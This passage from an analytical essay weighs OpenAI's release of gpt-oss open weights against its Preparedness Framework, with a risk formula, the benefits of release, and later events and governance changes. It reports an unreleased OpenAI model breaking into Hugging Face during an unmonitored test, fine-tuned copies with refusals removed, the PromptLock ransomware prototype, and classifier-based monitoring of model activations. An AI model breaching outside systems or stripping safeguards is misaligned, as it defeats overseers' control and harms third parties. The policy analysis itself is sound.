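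| An old test underestimated the model | Add safeguards or withdraw the model | Publish the correction |

Hosting is not perfectly reversible either. If a hosted model has already given someone dangerous instructions, closing the account does not take them back.

OpenAI had used this difference to defend keeping its weights private. In its 2024 comment to NTIA, OpenAI gave the example of state-backed hacking groups that had used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI worked with Microsoft to detect, study and disrupt the groups, and said it could not have stopped them if they had held the weights.

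OpenAI did not estimate how much harm this prevented, and the groups may have moved to other tools. But the example is awkward for gpt-oss. OpenAI did not rate the models these groups used as especially risky, yet it still found hackers worth disrupting on them, so it can benefit from watching how people use a model even when it rates that model below High.

### Reassessment in the Preparedness Framework

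Much of the Preparedness Framework depends on OpenAI's ability to act after a launch. In section 4.2, OpenAI says it expects to keep improving its safeguards and will review them if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working. In section 3.1, it commits to tracking new ways of eliciting capabilities and reassessing its tests when needed. Under the fast track in Appendix B, if OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety suddenly changes, SAG can handle the case urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with OpenAI's leadership.

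OpenAI's examples of how to measure a safeguard also assume a live service. They include how quickly the company patches a newly discovered jailbreak and how well its monitoring teams have caught misuse.

These provisions fit gpt-oss badly. There would be no safeguards to review under section 4.2, because OpenAI had judged the model to be below High and so didn't require any. The company could still repeat its malicious fine-tuning with newer methods and use the fast track if the model crossed the threshold. But OpenAI does not say what an immediate reaction would be for a model it has already released. It could alert governments and companies that sell synthetic DNA, or ask the firms that host gpt-oss to filter requests. A public warning would help defenders, but it would also tell attackers that the model was worth trying.

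Section 5, on governance and disclosure, commits OpenAI to publishing its test results and its reasons for major deployments, but not to retesting released models on any schedule or announcing that its verdict has changed. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, which could lead to new rules but not necessarily to new tests of old models.

One of the Preparedness Framework's criteria for tracking a capability is that the resulting harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The framework has no matching rule for deployments that cannot be undone, so the same High threshold applies whether or not OpenAI can withdraw a model after release. OpenAI requires a more demanding test for models whose weights it publishes, but it does not require them to stay further below the threshold.

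### The argument for a stricter standard

A critic could accept every score OpenAI reported and still think the evidence too weak to justify a release that cannot be undone.

1. A finding that a model is below High may be wrong.
2. If OpenAI hosts the model, it can limit the harm from a wrong finding after discovering the mistake.
3. If OpenAI has published the weights, it can do very little.
4. A wrong finding therefore does more harm, on average, when the weights are public.
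5. The more harm a mistake would do, the stronger the evidence should be before a company takes the risk.
6. So evidence that is good enough for hosting a model may not be good enough for publishing it.

OpenAI can underestimate its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes how, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

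The Hugging Face case involved a much newer model and a decision about monitoring, so it doesn't show that SAG was wrong about gpt-oss. But it shows the value of keeping control of a model. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. If it discovered a similar mistake about gpt-oss, it could not pause or require monitoring of the copies in circulation.

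The claims about harm and evidence can be put into a simple formula. Let *q* be the probability that a model cleared as below High is really High, *h* the expected harm per month while attackers can use it freely, and *D* the number of months that this lasts. If the benefits of the release are worth *B*, the release is worthwhile when

*q* · *h* · *D* < *B*, or *q* < *B* / (*h* · *D*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI would take three months to discover a mistake and add safeguards to a hosted model, while an open model would remain useful to attackers for 18 months. If the benefits were equal, the probability of error that OpenAI could tolerate would be six times lower for the open model. A company that accepted a 6 per cent chance of error for hosting should accept only 1 per cent for publishing. (The benefits of open weights also last longer, which would narrow the difference.)

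The best objection is that *D* might have been short even on the day of release. Copies of gpt-oss may exist for decades, but they add to the danger only while attackers cannot get something equally good elsewhere, and OpenAI had found other open models at about the same level in biology. There is then little reason to demand stricter evidence for gpt-oss in particular, unless one doubts that comparison or worries that every developer will reason this way and so keep raising the baseline.

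The conclusion also leaves open what a stricter standard would require. OpenAI could treat an open-weight model as High whenever it cannot rule out that the model has reached that level, as it did with the hosted ChatGPT agent. It could also set a lower capability threshold for published weights, or have a second team repeat the attack before launch. gpt-oss would probably have had difficulty meeting the first standard in biology, because its fine-tuned version was close to o3, which was itself a borderline case.

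A developer can also delay the irreversible step and learn from reversible ones first. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 and published the full weights only after it had seen no significant misuse of the smaller versions. For gpt-oss, it could have offered the larger model through its API for some months before publishing the weights. OpenAI would have learned how ordinary users misused or jailbroke the model, but little about people who fine-tune it, unless it also allowed fine-tuning and examined the results.

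Waiting is especially useful when better evidence is expected soon, because a company that holds back a model can still publish it later. In August 2025, Active Site was about to finish its laboratory trial with novices. The results turned out to be mostly reassuring, so after a six-month delay OpenAI would probably have made the same decision with better evidence. But OpenAI could not have known this in August, and a worse result would have come too late to stop the release.

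### The case for publishing gpt-oss

OpenAI's stated reasons were mainly about access. Altman said the company wanted to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible", according to Fortune (2025), and hoped the release would make new kinds of research possible. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had given more practical reasons when the company announced its plans. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted, he wrote that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, adjust their speed, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

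The models' American origin was also part of the case for releasing them. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches two open AI reasoning models* reported that Altman wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". It also said that the Trump administration was watching Chinese laboratories become prominent in open models, and that OpenAI hoped to please both the administration and developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss* reported that Altman described the release as part of a "democratic" AI infrastructure.

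Research is generally a strong argument for releasing weights. A researcher who has them can study a model's internal processing, retrain it and rerun an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Hosted access is no substitute. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models for 100,000 academic researchers. These models are far more capable than gpt-oss, but researchers cannot inspect their internal processing or test how easily an attacker could remove their safeguards. Work on tamper resistance, which OpenAI will need if it wants to publish stronger models, depends on open weights.

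Another benefit of open models is private use. In the model card, OpenAI wrote that they could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter. A hospital can run gpt-oss without sending patients' records to an American company.

OpenAI's scores complicate this example because the larger model did much better on health questions. At the highest reasoning setting, it scored 57.6 on HealthBench and 30.0 on the harder subset, while the smaller model scored 42.5 and 10.8. The larger model, which nearly matches o3, needs an 80 GB graphics processor, so a health ministry or a large hospital could use it but a small clinic probably could not. The clinic could run the smaller model on an ordinary computer, but that model does poorly on difficult cases. OpenAI also warned that neither model replaces a doctor.

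The defensive argument for release is that people who protect computer systems also get the model, and can use it on confidential code they would not send to an outside company. This is a sensible reason to publish a model with modest hacking skills. It would be weaker for a model with High capability, because a public release gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, without the head start for defenders that OpenAI had proposed to NTIA.

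The argument about Chinese models is harder to assess. A company choosing between open models may trust an American one more, and OpenAI gains influence over the tools that developers use. But anyone can retrain the model, so "democratic values" in the original weights do not constrain the people who modify them. That influence may well be valuable to OpenAI and the US government, but it does not make the release safer.

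Each month of delay also keeps the model from people who would have used it well, and they may build their products on something else. The harm to most users is moderate, though, because switching between open models is fairly easy and the rival models would remain available.

If attackers gained little from gpt-oss because they already had Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, then researchers and hospitals also gained less from it than they would have if there were no other open models. OpenAI can't count these rivals when it estimates the added risk and ignore them when it estimates the benefits. The remaining benefit comes from the advantages gpt-oss has over them, chiefly its low hardware requirements and its American developer, and the low hardware requirements also help attackers.

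The strongest case for release is narrower than Altman's statements suggest. OpenAI had good evidence that gpt-oss was below High in cybersecurity operations and weaker evidence that it was below High in biology. Because other open models were already available, a mistake would do less harm, and the benefits, though smaller than OpenAI claimed, were likely and widely shared. That seems a reasonable basis for publishing gpt-oss, but it would not be one for publishing a model well ahead of every other open model. An error would then expose people to a danger that nobody else had released.

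### What happened after the release

People began to modify the models almost at once. Hugging Face users uploaded copies that no longer refused requests. Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell, used a small amount of further training to make gpt-oss-20b behave like a raw language model, which continues a text without reasoning first. These versions show that others could remove the refusals, as OpenAI had warned, but not whether anyone could raise the model to High capability.

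OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes in a public red-teaming contest to find new safety problems in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, and promised to publish a report and a set of test questions based on the confirmed findings. Contestants worked mainly on the model's behaviour as released, so they could find jailbreaks or deceptive answers but could not check whether a well-funded attacker could make the larger model dangerous. OpenAI could fix the faults they found only in later models, whereas a company can fix a hosted model for all its users. The findings could still help developers who add their own protections to gpt-oss.

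The best-known example of malicious software built on gpt-oss was a research project. In late August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) that used gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts as it ran. ESET called it PromptLock. Researchers at New York University then said they had made it as a prototype.

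PromptLock therefore isn't evidence of criminal use, but it illustrates what OpenAI can no longer see. The program did not need an OpenAI account, so the company had no traffic to monitor and no account to shut down. ESET learned of it because someone had uploaded samples to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, which a careful criminal would not do.

No attack on the scale that the Preparedness Framework covers is known to have involved gpt-oss. An event of that size would be hard to miss, so this is decent evidence that the release has not yet led to one. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has used gpt-oss for smaller crimes or to prepare a large attack. A group that used gpt-oss on its own computers to plan a biological attack might go unnoticed for years, and investigators who caught it might never learn which model it had used.

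Government testers have used gpt-oss more as a point of comparison for other models than as a subject of safety testing. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, including gpt-oss. The comparison is useful for choosing between models, but the center did not try to repeat OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, so the results neither strengthen nor weaken the main safety claim.

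#### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, open-weight versions of the August models fine-tuned to classify content. A developer writes a policy, such as a ban on fake reviews, and the model reasons about whether a piece of text breaks it. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model. Companies that host open models can use these classifiers to build some of the monitoring they lose by not using OpenAI's service, but the classifiers do not address a user who runs a model alone and does not want to be monitored.

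OpenAI did not repeat the malicious fine-tuning. It reasoned that its worst-case estimates from August still applied because it had trained the new models without additional biological or cybersecurity data. It did check how the models behaved as ordinary chatbots, since people could use them that way whatever OpenAI recommended.

This follows the Preparedness Framework. In a footnote to section 3.2, OpenAI says that when it fine-tunes a model that is below the High threshold, the new model will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. That reasoning is sound for gpt-oss-safeguard, because an attacker who wanted a weapon would gain little by starting from a classifier instead of the original model, and the classifier came out less than three months after the original.

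The footnote could cause trouble over time because OpenAI's August 2025 finding was about the attacks that were realistic then. If the company kept publishing gpt-oss variants under that finding for several years, each new release would rely on an older estimate of what attackers can do. If such findings expired after, say, a year, OpenAI would have to do one more round of fine-tuning, but the public would also learn whether the original model was still below High.

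OpenAI has since concentrated on hosted products. It lists nine releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026, including GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and describes none of them as open-weight.

### OpenAI's safety rules in 2026

OpenAI published a second governance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers less severe events than the Preparedness Framework. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

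The Preparedness Framework's section on mitigation says that OpenAI chooses protections "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy", the one phrase there that clearly bears on published weights. The section doesn't explain what an open-weight release would require. A company could read the phrase as requiring extra caution when it cannot take a model back, or only as noting that different products need different safeguards.

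Two other passages come closer to the stricter standard. OpenAI says it applies "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. It also commits to recording why it considers a model's risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. For gpt-oss, this record could have listed a better fine-tuning method or a cheap program that fixed the model's trouble with long tasks. Outsiders could then have watched for those developments, provided OpenAI published the list.

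However, both passages apply to hosted and open models alike, and OpenAI does not say that the margin should be wider when a release is permanent. Other parts of the document depend on OpenAI keeping control of a model after release. For harmful manipulation, such as propaganda campaigns, OpenAI suggests that monitoring after deployment may work better than testing a model beforehand. OpenAI has no such monitoring for an open-weight model, so it would have to rely on the tests it considers less suitable.

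OpenAI says that it may learn of a safety incident from activity outside its own platform, and that it will investigate and report incidents to the authorities where the law requires. This process could therefore cover an attack that used a downloaded copy of gpt-oss. OpenAI could find out what had happened and tell a regulator, but it could not stop the attackers from using their copy again.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. According to Constantin, the rewrite was prompted by the breach of Hugging Face and the discovery that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI controlled the weights of the models involved in both events. The most concrete change Constantin describes is a form of monitoring in which classifiers examine the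 model's internal activity at every token and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes, using about 20 per cent more computing. Only the operator of a model can impose this monitoring, and an attacker with a private copy would have no reason to do so.

OpenAI could also revise its view of Astra before releasing it. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had gathered more evidence since its earlier warning and now believed the model met the Critical threshold. It kept Astra under its own control while it ran the extra tests and strengthened the safeguards. With gpt-oss, OpenAI had that control only until it published the weights.

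In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections more generally, from research through internal use to public deployment. OpenAI relies on alignment, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring. Only alignment, the model's trained tendency to behave as intended, is part of the weights, and an attacker can train it away. As OpenAI's models pass the High and Critical thresholds, its case for deploying them depends increasingly on controls that it operates itself, so it cannot use that case to justify publishing the models' weights.
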